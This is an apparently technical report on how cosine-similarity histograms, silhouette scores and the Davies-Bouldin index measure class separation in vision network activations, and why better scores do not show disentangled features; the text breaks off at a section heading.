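# Measuring feature separation in vision networks with cosine-similarity histograms, silhouette scores and the Davies-Bouldin index

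## Classes, neurons and features: what is being separated

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". It computes these scores from the pixels through many layers of neurons. Each neuron turns the previous layer's output into a number, its activation. Together, the activations of one layer form an intermediate description of the picture. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often record these descriptions for a few thousand labelled images and check whether images of the same class have similar descriptions.

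Researchers commonly use three measures of class separation. A histogram of cosine similarities shows the angles between pairs of descriptions. The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index both compare distances within classes to distances between them, and a better score means, roughly, that the classes lie further apart relative to their own spread. Some researchers also read a better score as a sign that the network's internal features are less entangled, or that the network is easier to interpret. That reading needs a further argument, because it draws a conclusion about features from a measurement of classes.

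### The activation table

When N images are run through a trained network, the activations of a layer with D neurons form a table with N rows and D columns. Each row is the layer's activation vector for one image, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the images. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, also defines a representation as this table.

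The D numbers in a row can serve as coordinates, making each image a point in a D-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each network has its own, and the twelfth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the twelfth neuron of another. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers usually treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary.

A convolutional layer, the standard building block of vision networks, applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so each filter (or "channel") yields a grid of numbers. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the last convolutional stage has 2,048 channels, each with a 7 by 7 grid for an input of the usual size. Laying these grids end to end gives a vector of 100,352 numbers. More often, researchers replace each grid with its mean, which is called average pooling and leaves 2,048 numbers, one per channel.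 *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. Pooling keeps how strongly a channel responded over the whole picture but discards where it responded.

In a ResNet, the pooled vector is also the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Most published separation scores use this vector.

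### Rows, columns and directions

Comparing rows of the images-by-dimensions table means comparing images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes the usual way to compare a network with human similarity judgments, which is to compute cosine similarity, or the closely related Pearson correlation, for every pair of rows. With 10,000 images, there are just under 50 million pairs. If the images have class labels, one can sort the pairs into same-class and different-class groups and see how far the two groups differ.

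Comparing columns means comparing neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show how much the result depends on the way a network distributes its features over its neurons. Suppose one network gives each feature its own neuron, while each neuron in a second network mixes three of the same features equally. Under the paper's assumptions (uncorrelated features, normalised columns), the best match between a neuron in the first network and one in the second has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent the same features.

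The table does not list directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A direction may track a property of the picture that no single neuron tracks, but finding such directions takes a further method. Klindt and colleagues tried several methods on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They scored each direction by how much the five images that activate it most resemble one another. Directions from k-means, a standard clustering method, scored higher than the layer's 256 individual neurons. This score is rough because a separate network measures the resemblance, and its agreement with human judgments on early layers reached an area under the curve of only 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Still, the result fits a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues, reported in the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*,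 that single neurons in vision networks were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

Directions like these are candidates for features, a term with no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as a feature. The second is any property that people understand, but a network may pick up a real regularity that nobody has a word for yet. The third, which they tentatively adopt, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a curved edge, and a class is a label that somebody attached to the whole picture.

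### A layer that encodes "cat", "fur" and "indoors"

The features a layer encodes can differ from the classes a network predicts. For example, a hypothetical network that tells cats from dogs might have a layer of three neurons that encodes three features: whether the animal is a cat, whether it has fur, and whether the scene is indoors. "Cat" is both a class and a feature. "Fur" and "indoors" are only features, since some cats and dogs are hairless and both animals can be indoors or outdoors.

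This layer could have two designs. In the shared design, the first neuron adds "cat" and "fur", the second adds "cat" and "indoors", and the third adds "fur" and "indoors". The "cat" feature has strength 10, and the other two have strength 1. In the separate design, each feature has its own neuron, and the strong feature is "indoors", with strength 10.

| Image | Shared design | Separate design |
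|---|---|---|
| Furry cat, indoors | (11, 11, 2) | (1, 1, 10) |
| Furry cat, outdoors | (11, 10, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Hairless cat, indoors | (10, 11, 1) | (1, 0, 10) |
| Hairless cat, outdoors | (10, 10, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Furry dog, indoors | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 10) |
| Furry dog, outdoors | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Hairless dog, indoors | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 10) |
| Hairless dog, outdoors | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

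In the shared design, the classes are far apart. Any two cats, or any two dogs, are at most 2.5 apart, while the closest cat and dog are about 12.9 apart. But every neuron responds to two unrelated features. If the third neuron has an activation of 1, the animal may be furry and outdoors or hairless and indoors, and we cannot tell which from that neuron alone.

In the separate design, by contrast, each neuron carries exactly one feature, but the centres of the two classes are only 1 apart, and every image sits about 5 from the centre of its own class. A furry cat indoors is closer to a furry dog indoors (distance 1) than to a furry cat outdoors (distance 10). Any score based on distances between labelled groups will therefore be poor for this layer.

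These numbers were chosen to show that class separation and tidy features can occur without each other. How often this happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Real networks also contain neurons like those in the shared design. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated inputs. Their example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was responding to some subtle look that cats and cars share, they generated images that excite it strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each as a separate thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons in machine learning back to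 at least Nguyen and colleagues in 2016.

Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, their connection represents 25 possible relations between meanings.

Polysemantic channels also occur in the layer where most separation scores come from. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Channel 1660 matters for recognising both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and it draws on largely different channels in the layer below for each. The other 2,047 channels can still keep clocks and cauliflowers far apart. Hesse and colleagues also note that a channel that serves several classes need not be polysemantic, because it may detect one thing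 that the classes have in common, as with breeds of dog.

Olah and colleagues proposed a reason why training produces such neurons. They followed a car detector in InceptionV1 that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no clean car detector and instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. Elhage and colleagues defined superposition more precisely, as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions, and demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data.

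Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a layer of two neurons can represent only two features without interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours, in which red points lie along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has a cosine of −1/2.

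To read a feature back, project the activation vector onto the direction of that feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the result into a signal and cross-talk. For feature i with strength f_i and direction w_i of length 1,

reading_i = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j

The sum on the right is interference, which is what the other active features add to the reading because their directions are not at right angles to w_i. If the picture contains only red, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns them into 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. With red and green both at strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right colours appear at half their strength. With all three colours equally present, the three directions cancel and the activation vector is zero,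 the same as for a picture with no colour in it, so no method of reading the vector can distinguish the two pictures.

Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity. It also works much better in high dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. By the Welch bound, some pair among d directions in m dimensions must have a cosine of at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) in absolute value. For three directions in a plane this minimum is 1/2, which the colours attain. For 20,480 features in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's penultimate layer, ten features per neuron, it is only 0.021. If the features were arranged so that every overlap was near this minimum, ten other features at full strength would add at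 most about 0.2 of cross-talk. With a hundred, the worst case would be about 2, twice the signal.

Superposition thus forces neurons to be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If two features lie on two neurons, one each, and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The shared design above is a similar case, with three features in three neurons. Training can also leave several features on one neuron even when there are neurons to spare. The random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations then keeps them there. How much each mechanism contributes in real networks is unknown. For large language models, *Understanding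 AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis.

### Three claims under one phrase

"The features are well separated" can mean at least three things, and some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) uses "entanglement" for how close images of the same class lie compared with images of different classes. Low entanglement in that sense describes rows and labels. A researcher who works on polysemantic neurons will take "less entangled representations" to mean something other than better class separation.

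The 2019 usage corresponds to the claim that classes form compact groups. The shared design satisfies it and the separate design fails it.

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on frozen activation vectors, tests the weaker claim that a linear rule can tell the classes apart. Both designs pass this test. In the separate design, the rule only has to check whether the first neuron exceeds 1/2, however much the classes overlap by distance. If classes are compact enough that every activation vector x lies closer to the centre of its own class than to any other centre, they are also linearly separable, but the converse does not hold. For such compact classes, assigning each image to the nearest centre makes no mistakes, and this rule is linear: in the difference ‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² between the squared distances to two centres a and b, the term ‖x‖² cancels, leaving a weighted sum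 of the activations plus a constant.

The remaining claim is that one can read and change each feature without affecting the others. In the strict version, every feature has its own neuron, as in the separate design. A looser version requires only some readout for each feature. Even the shared design meets this requirement, since adding the first two neurons' activations, subtracting the third's and halving the result gives the exact strength of "cat". But working out this formula requires knowing which features the layer encodes and how it mixes them, and in a trained network neither is usually known.

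Researchers who report better class separation as evidence of less entangled features are inferring a claim about features from a claim about compact classes. The cosine-similarity histogram, the silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index are usually computed from only the rows and their class labels. Features such as fur and indoors have no labels, so these measures do not treat them as groups. We need to know which of the three claims a better score supports, and under what conditions.

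## How the three scores are computed

All three scores are computed from the activation vectors of one layer, with one vector per image. To illustrate the arithmetic for each score, suppose a layer has two neurons and four images pass through it. The two images of class A produce the vectors (3, 0) and (5, 0), and the two images of class B produce (0, 3) and (0, 5). The two vectors in each class are 2 apart, and each class lies along its own axis.

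### The silhouette score

Clustering algorithms sort unlabelled data points into groups. Many of them return as many groups as the user asks for, even if the data contain none, so Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a way to judge the result. For each point i, it needs two mean distances:

a(i) = mean distance from i to the other points in its own group

b(i) = mean distance from i to the points of the nearest other group

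The nearest other group is the one for which this mean is smallest. The silhouette of the point is then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Dividing by the larger of the two distances keeps s(i) between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other. A value of 0 means it is equally far, on average, from its own group and the nearest other group, and a negative value means it is closer, on average, to another group. For a point that is alone in its group, a(i) is undefined, and Rousseeuw set s(i) to 0. The silhouette score of the whole data set is the mean of s(i) over all points.

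The point (3, 0) has a = 2. Its distances to the two points of class B are √18 and √34, or about 4.243 and 5.831, so b is about 5.037 and s is 1 − 2/5.037, or 0.603. For (5, 0), a is again 2, b is about 6.451 and s is 0.690. Class B mirrors class A, so the silhouette score of the four points is the mean of these two values, 0.646 (exactly 1 − √2/4).

Rousseeuw tried the method on distances between twelve countries, which he obtained by asking political science students how different the countries seemed. Using the same distances each time, he got a mean silhouette of 0.28 with two clusters and 0.33 with three. No other number of clusters did better, so he preferred three. He also suggested using silhouettes to compare clustering algorithms on the same data.

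### The Davies-Bouldin index

David Davies and Donald Bouldin published their index in 1979, in *A Cluster Separation Measure*. It works with the centres of the groups instead of all pairs of points. Bianco, Celona and Napoletano (2020), in *Disentangling Image Distortions in Deep Feature Space*, give the version in common use:

DB = (1/K) Σ_k max_{l≠k} (δ_k + δ_l) / Δ_kl

K is the number of groups, δ_k is the mean distance from the points in group k to the group's centre, and Δ_kl is the distance between the centres of groups k and l. For each group k, we compute the ratio (δ_k + δ_l)/Δ_kl with every other group l and keep the largest. The Davies-Bouldin index is the mean of these K largest ratios. It has a minimum of 0 and no maximum, and lower values indicate better separation.

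In the example, the centres are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are √32, or about 5.657, apart. Every point is 1 from its centre, so the index is (1 + 1)/5.657, or 0.354. (That 0.646 and 0.354 add up to 1 is a coincidence.)

The original definition also allows other measures of spread, such as the root mean square distance to the centre. Using the root mean square gives the same index for the four points, but a higher index when distances to the centre vary within a class.

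The Davies-Bouldin index keeps only the worst ratio for each class, so one widely spread class can worsen the result for several others. *Silhouette Value (R)*, a page from the clustering evaluation framework ClustEval, describes the silhouette as less prone to outliers because it uses all pairwise distances.

Like the silhouette, the Davies-Bouldin index can be used to choose how many groups to divide the data into. An analyst runs a clustering algorithm for two groups, three groups and so on, computes the index each time, and keeps the grouping with the lowest value.

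### Class labels in place of clusters

Researchers who study vision networks reverse this procedure. They keep the grouping fixed, using the images' class labels, and vary the data, taking activation vectors from different layers or networks. The formulas stay the same, but the result now describes how closely the labels match compact groups in a given activation space.

Gauss, Scheipl and Herrmann (2025), in *DCSI*, consider this reuse reasonable, since an index that can score any grouping can also score the one defined by the labels. But they warn that classes need not form clusters. Two classes can divide one even cloud of points along a straight line, with no gap between them. A class can also consist of two distant clumps, as "bird" might if a layer places flying birds far from perched ones. In both cases a linear classifier may make no mistakes, but the silhouette score would still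 be modest because it is higher for compact, roughly spherical groups.

The scores depend as much on the choice of labels as on the activation vectors. Suppose the labels in the example recorded the object's size instead of its kind, so that (3, 0) and (0, 3) were "small" and (5, 0) and (0, 5) were "large". The silhouette score would fall from 0.646 to −0.262 and the Davies-Bouldin index would rise from 0.354 to 4, even though the network and its activations had not changed.

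### Cosine-similarity histograms

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the sum of the products of their coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It depends only on the angle between the vectors. To make a histogram, one computes it for every pair of images, divides the range from −1 to 1 into narrow bins, and plots how many pairs fall into each bin.

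The four example points form six pairs. The points in each of the two same-class pairs are 2 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine similarity is 1. The four different-class pairs are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Over all six pairs, the mean cosine similarity is 0.333 and the standard deviation is 0.471.

The mean reports how strongly the whole set of vectors points in one common direction. If one scales all N vectors to length 1 and calls their average m, then

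mean cosine = (N‖m‖² − 1) / (N − 1)

which for thousands of images is practically ‖m‖². In the example, m is (1/2, 1/2) and ‖m‖² is 1/2, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.333 again. In layers that end with a ReLU, no activation is negative, so no cosine can be negative either, and a mean well above 0 is nothing unusual. The standard deviation reports how much the angles vary from pair to pair.

Neither number uses the labels. A histogram of all pairs pools same-class and different-class pairs, and its mean is a weighted average of the two:

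mean of all pairs = p × (mean of same-class pairs) + (1 − p) × (mean of different-class pairs)

Here p is the share of same-class pairs. With ten classes of equal size, p is only about 0.1, so the histogram mostly shows pairs from different classes. This makes a shift in the histogram hard to interpret. Suppose same-class pairs have a mean cosine of 0.8 and different-class pairs 0.3, which gives an overall mean of 0.35. The overall mean falls to 0.30 if the mean for different-class pairs drops to about 0.24, in which case the classes have moved apart. It also falls to 0.30 if the mean for same-class pairs drops to 0.3, in which case images of the same class are no more alike, on average, than images of different classes.

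Separate histograms for same-class and different-class pairs solve this problem. Each is scaled to its own total, because otherwise the same-class histogram would be too small to see. The distance between their means and the amount they overlap then describe how well the classes are separated by angle. For the four points, the same-class histogram is a single bar at 1 and the different-class histogram is a single bar at 0. If the points were instead labelled "small" and "large", the histogram of all pairs would stay the same, but all same-class pairs would have a cosine of 0 and half of the different-class pairs would have a cosine of 1.

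### Choices that change the number

A published score depends on which layer was used, how its activations were pooled and whether the images came from the training set, and a reader cannot recover these choices from the score. Each layer has its own activation space, and average pooling discards where in the picture a channel responded. Training adjusts the network's weights to sort the training images, so their classes tend to be better separated than those of new images.

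The silhouette score can be computed with any measure of distance. With cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, every point in the example is at distance 0 from the other member of its class and at distance 1 from the points in the other class. The silhouette score is then 1, the maximum, instead of 0.646. Both values are correct, so a silhouette score is ambiguous if a paper reports it without naming the distance.

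Researchers also differ in whether they average silhouettes over images or over classes. The two averages agree when classes are the same size. Suppose instead that 900 images of one class have a mean silhouette of 0.6, and 100 images of another class have a mean of 0.1. Averaging over images gives 0.55, and averaging over classes gives 0.35. In *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering*, Sträng and Dinh (2025) recommend averaging over classes when class sizes differ and the small classes matter. Bianco and colleagues also average over classes.

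Many studies reduce the number of dimensions in the activation vectors before scoring them, often with principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the data and keeps only the directions with the most variance. In the example, one direction accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. Keeping only that direction raises the silhouette score from 0.646 to 0.746 and lowers the Davies-Bouldin index from 0.354 to 0.250. Both scores improve because the discarded direction contained only differences within the classes. In other data, PCA can instead discard a direction that separates two classes.

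PCA is a projection, so it can shrink distances but never stretch them. t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in the plane, can do both. It uses a bell curve to convert the distances from each image to all others into probabilities of being neighbours. It sets the width of the curve separately for each image, so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves points in the plane until their neighbour probabilities resemble the original ones.

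A t-SNE plot shows tight and loose groups at similar sizes, and the width of the gaps between them has little to do with the original distances. The plot also depends on the chosen number of neighbours and often on the random starting positions. A silhouette score or Davies-Bouldin index computed from the plotted coordinates therefore measures how well the classes separate in the plot, and it can differ between two runs on the same activation vectors. Papers that include a t-SNE plot should still report scores computed from the activation vectors.

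### Where the silhouette cut-offs come from

Authors often call silhouette scores above 0.7 strong, above 0.5 reasonable, and above 0.25 weak. This scale comes from *Finding Groups in Data*, a 1990 textbook on cluster analysis by Leonard Kaufman and Rousseeuw. Some credit it to Rousseeuw's 1987 article, which contains no such cut-offs.

Later sources report the scale differently. DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn't mean they are real* gives the book's lowest cut-off as 0.25, below which there is no substantial structure. *Evaluating performance of health care facilities at meeting HIV-indicator reporting requirements*, a study of Kenyan clinics, puts it at 0.2. *Robust statistical tools for identifying multiple stellar populations in globular clusters* (2021) is much stricter, treating scores between 0.5 and 0.7 as suspect and anything lower as unreliable. The four-point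 example's score of 0.646 would therefore be reasonable on the scale in the clinic study but suspect on the one in the star-cluster paper.

All these sources use the score to grade the output of a clustering algorithm and find out whether the data contain clusters at all. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020), for example, describes a score above 0.5 as evidence for clustering. Kaufman and Rousseeuw defined their silhouette coefficient as the highest mean silhouette over all the numbers of clusters tried. A study that scores class labels doesn't search over numbers of clusters, because the classes are already defined, and its score can be 0.2 even when a linear probe makes no mistakes.

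Even for clustering, a fixed scale for interpreting silhouette scores is doubtful. Rousseeuw warned against taking a high average at face value, using the example of seven identical points and one distant outlier, which have an average silhouette of 0.88 when split into two clusters. Sträng and Dinh show that the highest reachable score also differs between data sets. For each point, they compare its mean distance to its m nearest neighbours with its mean distance to all remaining points, and choose the m that gives the best ratio. No grouping can give the point a higher silhouette than the one calculated from that ratio. Averaging these values over all points gives an upper limit for the whole data set.

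The ceiling for the four example points is 0.646, which classes A and B reach. No grouping of these points can therefore count as strong, even if it separates the classes cleanly. Two networks produce different sets of points from the same images, so their ceilings can also differ.

### Comparisons inside one network

The scores are more reliable when the network, images and labels stay fixed and only the layer changes. Bianco and colleagues made 783 distorted copies of 29 photographs by adding noise, blur or JPEG compression at nine strengths each. They ran the copies through five networks trained on ImageNet, average-pooled each layer's output, and grouped the resulting features by type of distortion. Their index is the mean of the silhouette score, the Davies-Bouldin index and the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variance between groups with the variance within them. Before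 averaging, they rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 across all layers and networks, and reversed Davies-Bouldin so that higher is better.

In ResNet-50, this index was 0.455 after the first convolution, 0.727 after the first block of layers, and 0.462 after the last block, so distortions were easiest to tell apart early in the network. Networks with random weights scored clearly lower, which means the separation came at least partly from training. PCA raised the index further in four of the five networks, with a peak at two dimensions, but in Inception-v3 two dimensions lowered it. Because of the rescaling, these values mean little outside the study, and adding a sixth network could change them all.

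"Disentangling" in the study's title refers to groups of images. Bianco and colleagues did not test whether single channels respond to single distortions. They also checked whether the distance between a distorted picture's activation vector and its original's, in each network's best layer, could predict how people rate image quality. SqueezeNet's best layer, which had the highest index of all at 0.808, did well on two databases of human ratings. On two others, the highest correlation came from AlexNet's best layer, whose index of 0.621 was the lowest among the five best layers.

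In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) use the scores more as originally intended, to grade groups found by a clustering algorithm. They studied GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and collected 24,000 activation vectors per layer from 24 tabletop tasks. They also tried reweighting the vectors for parts of the image and instruction by how much the movement part of the model uses each. The table gives their scores averaged across layers.

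| Vectors | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.084 | 1.473 | 15,704 |
| Reweighted | 0.136 | 1.362 | 3,835 |
| PCA | 0.132 | 1.586 | 26 |
| Reweighted, then PCA | 0.164 | 1.468 | 7 |

Wulff and colleagues report the step from 0.084 to 0.136 as a 62 per cent improvement in the silhouette score, but the number of clusters also fell by three quarters. Before the step, there were 15,704 clusters for 24,000 vectors, so at least 7,400 vectors must have been alone in their cluster, and each of these counts as 0 by Rousseeuw's convention. The reweighted vectors also come from the part of the model that processes images and text, while most of the unmodified ones come from the part that plans movements. The improvement therefore reflects changes in both the vectors and the grouping, and it is impossible to determine from the scores how much each contributed.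 PCA without reweighting raised the silhouette score but made the Davies-Bouldin index worse, so the two scores can disagree about whether separation improved.

All four silhouette scores would count as "no substantial structure" on the textbook scale. Wulff and colleagues nonetheless describe the clusters as disentangling features of time and movement, partly because different clusters involve different arm positions. They also tested whether the clusters were easy to name, using a separate vision-language model to describe what the five samples nearest each cluster's centre had in common and a second model to score how well this description matched the video frames. Reweighting alone lowered the match in all four movement layers they tested, in one case from 0.226 to 0.206. The drops range from 0.004 to 0.020, with standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.024, so they are weak evidence that the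 descriptions got worse. Still, the clusters did not become easier to describe when the silhouette score rose.

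## Mathematical results: what the scores can and cannot register

Before we can interpret a difference between two networks' scores as a difference between their features, we need to know which changes to an activation space affect the scores. We can calculate the effect of several simple changes directly.

### Four changes to the four-point example

The four-point example has class A at (3, 0) and (5, 0) and class B at (0, 3) and (0, 5). The table shows how four changes, each applied separately to these points, affect the scores.

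| Change | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| Add (10, 10) to every point | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.963 |
| Multiply the first channel by 10 | 0.710 | 0.274 | 0.333 |
| Stretch the direction (1, 1) by 10 | −0.265 | 2.512 | 0.987 |

The rotation turns (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). Class A moves to (2.12, 2.12) and (3.54, 3.54), and class B to (−2.12, 2.12) and (−3.54, 3.54). The second neuron, which used to respond only to class B, now responds equally to both classes. But all distances and angles stay the same, so none of the scores changes.

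In a layer with any number of neurons and one feature per neuron, a suitable rotation spreads every feature over many neurons without changing any of the three scores. The scores therefore don't measure whether features line up with neurons, which is what disentanglement means in the strict sense. Better scores could still correlate with closer alignment in trained networks, but showing this would require examining the neurons.

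Adding (10, 10) to every point doesn't change the distances between them, so the silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index stay the same. But cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, and all four points now lie in nearly the same direction from it. The mean cosine of different-class pairs rises from 0 to 0.946, while the mean for same-class pairs falls only from 1 to 0.998. Someone who saw only the overall mean of 0.963 might conclude that the classes had merged. Subtracting the average activation vector from every point before computing the cosines removes the effect, and the overall mean is then −0.329 with or without the shift.

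Multiplying the first channel by 10 moves class A to (30, 0) and (50, 0), which spreads the class out but also moves it farther from class B. The silhouettes of class A's two points fall from 0.603 and 0.690 to 0.340 and 0.601, while those of class B both rise to 0.950. The mean silhouette score improves to 0.710 and the Davies-Bouldin index to 0.274, although only the unit of one channel has changed. The cosines stay the same only because every point in the example lies on an axis.

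The last change multiplies each point's component along the diagonal by 10 and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Class A moves to (16.5, 13.5) and (27.5, 22.5), and class B moves to the mirror images of these points. The two points in each class are now 14.2 apart, but (16.5, 13.5) is only 4.2 from its mirror image in class B. Both scores become very poor, even though the line x = y still separates the classes and a linear probe still makes no mistakes.

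If we label the points "small" and "large" instead, the same stretch has the opposite effect. The silhouette score rises from −0.262 to 0.616, and the Davies-Bouldin index falls from 4 to 0.4. Which labelling forms compact groups depends on how far the points spread in each direction.

Multiplying all activations by the same positive number changes none of the scores, because the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin formulas use ratios of distances, and cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. Invariance to uniform scaling is not enough to make the scores comparable across architectures.

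### How the next layer can undo the changes

These changes would matter less if they also changed what the network does. But the next layer can compensate for all of them. Suppose that it computes Wh + b from an activation vector h, where W is its table of weights and b a list of constants. If we replace h with h′ = Dh + c, where D is any invertible matrix, we can also replace the weights with W′ = WD⁻¹ and the constants with b′ = b − WD⁻¹c. Then

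W′h′ + b′ = WD⁻¹(Dh + c) + b − WD⁻¹c = Wh + b

and the network's outputs are the same for every image.

In the example, let the score for class A be x, the activation of the first neuron. After each change, the next layer can recover x from the new activations x′ and y′:

- after the rotation, as (x′ + y′)/√2
- after the addition, as x′ − 10
- after the channel scaling, as x′/10
- after the stretch, as 0.55x′ − 0.45y′

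For the point that moved from (3, 0) to (16.5, 13.5), the last formula gives 9.075 − 6.075 = 3, as it should.

The same algebra applies to features such as fur. If a weighted sum of neurons gives a feature's strength before the change, another weighted sum gives it afterwards. All five versions of the example therefore contain the same linearly readable information, but their silhouette scores range from −0.265 to 0.710.

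Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the effect on cosine similarity in trained networks, including a small convolutional network with 68 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Cain applied an invertible matrix to this network's penultimate activation vectors and the inverse to the classifier's weights. All predictions stayed the same, and the class scores differed only by rounding errors of about 0.00001, but the cosine similarity of a pair of images changed by 0.05 on average.

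The change also affected which images were closest to each other. Cain compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.72, which corresponds to keeping about 8.4 of the ten neighbours. This is a moderate shift for one particular matrix, and a more extreme matrix could produce a much larger one. Cain did not compute silhouette scores or Davies-Bouldin indices.

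### Where ReLU limits the argument

Cain's matrix is an extra linear step applied to the penultimate layer's output. Most layers in vision networks have no such step. They compute a weighted sum z for each neuron, apply a ReLU, and pass the result on. To build a change into a layer's weights, we have to make it before the ReLU, where it must have the same effect as it would afterwards.

Scaling a channel by a positive number meets this condition, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's architecture and outputs stay the same but its scores change. Average pooling preserves the scaling, since the mean of a grid also grows by a factor of 10. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to that of the block before it, so a channel needs the same factor in every block of a stage.

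A general rotation does not meet the condition. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Stretching the diagonal also fails on this input, because the result is (5.5, 4.5) if the stretch comes after the ReLU and (1, 0) if it comes before. Adding a constant meets the condition only for neurons whose weighted sum never falls below zero.

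An ordinary ReLU network's channels can be rescaled in many ways, with the weights adjusted so that the network still computes exactly the same function, but this usually isn't possible when its activations are rotated. In layers without a ReLU, such as the linear embedding layers at the end of some networks, any invertible linear change to the activations can be offset in this way.

Even with this limit, the scores do not show what individual neurons respond to, because we compute them from the activation vectors alone, and two networks' vectors can differ by a rotation even if the networks are not exact twins. A ReLU cannot output the negative numbers in the rotated example, but adding 4 to the first neuron's activations gives (6.12, 2.12), (7.54, 3.54), (1.88, 2.12) and (0.46, 3.54), which a ReLU layer could produce. The silhouette score is still 0.646 and the Davies-Bouldin index is still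 0.354, even though the second neuron responds equally to both classes.

Training also restricts how far channels can drift in scale. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights contribute p to this sum and its outgoing weights contribute q. Scaling the neuron by c changes the total to

c²p + q/c²

which is lowest when c⁴ = q/p. If p and q are equal, a factor of 10 raises the total from 2p to about 100p, so training with weight decay is unlikely to end with such an extreme scaling. But the penalty favours the scale that keeps the weights small, which need not be the one that best reflects how much the channel matters. Without such a penalty, the scale depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm.

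### Whitening

Whitening the activation vectors before scoring them is one way to remove the dependence on scale. Whitening subtracts the mean and rescales the space so that the data have the same variance in every direction. Cain describes this as fixing the coordinates. If two sets of activation vectors differ only by an invertible matrix and a shift, their whitened versions differ at most by a rotation or reflection, which does not affect the scores.

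After whitening, all five versions of the four-point example have a silhouette score of 0.12 and a Davies-Bouldin index of 1.06, much worse than the original 0.646 and 0.354. The scores worsen because 94 per cent of the variance in the original points lies in the direction that separates the classes, and whitening gives the other direction equal weight. Equal weighting is appropriate if the size of the variance is not meaningful, but we cannot determine this from the activation vectors alone. Whitening also magnifies noise in directions with little variance, and estimating those directions well takes many images when there are 2,048 channels.

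Even whitened scores contain no information about whether features line up with neurons, because they do not change under rotation either.

### Cosine similarity in learned embeddings

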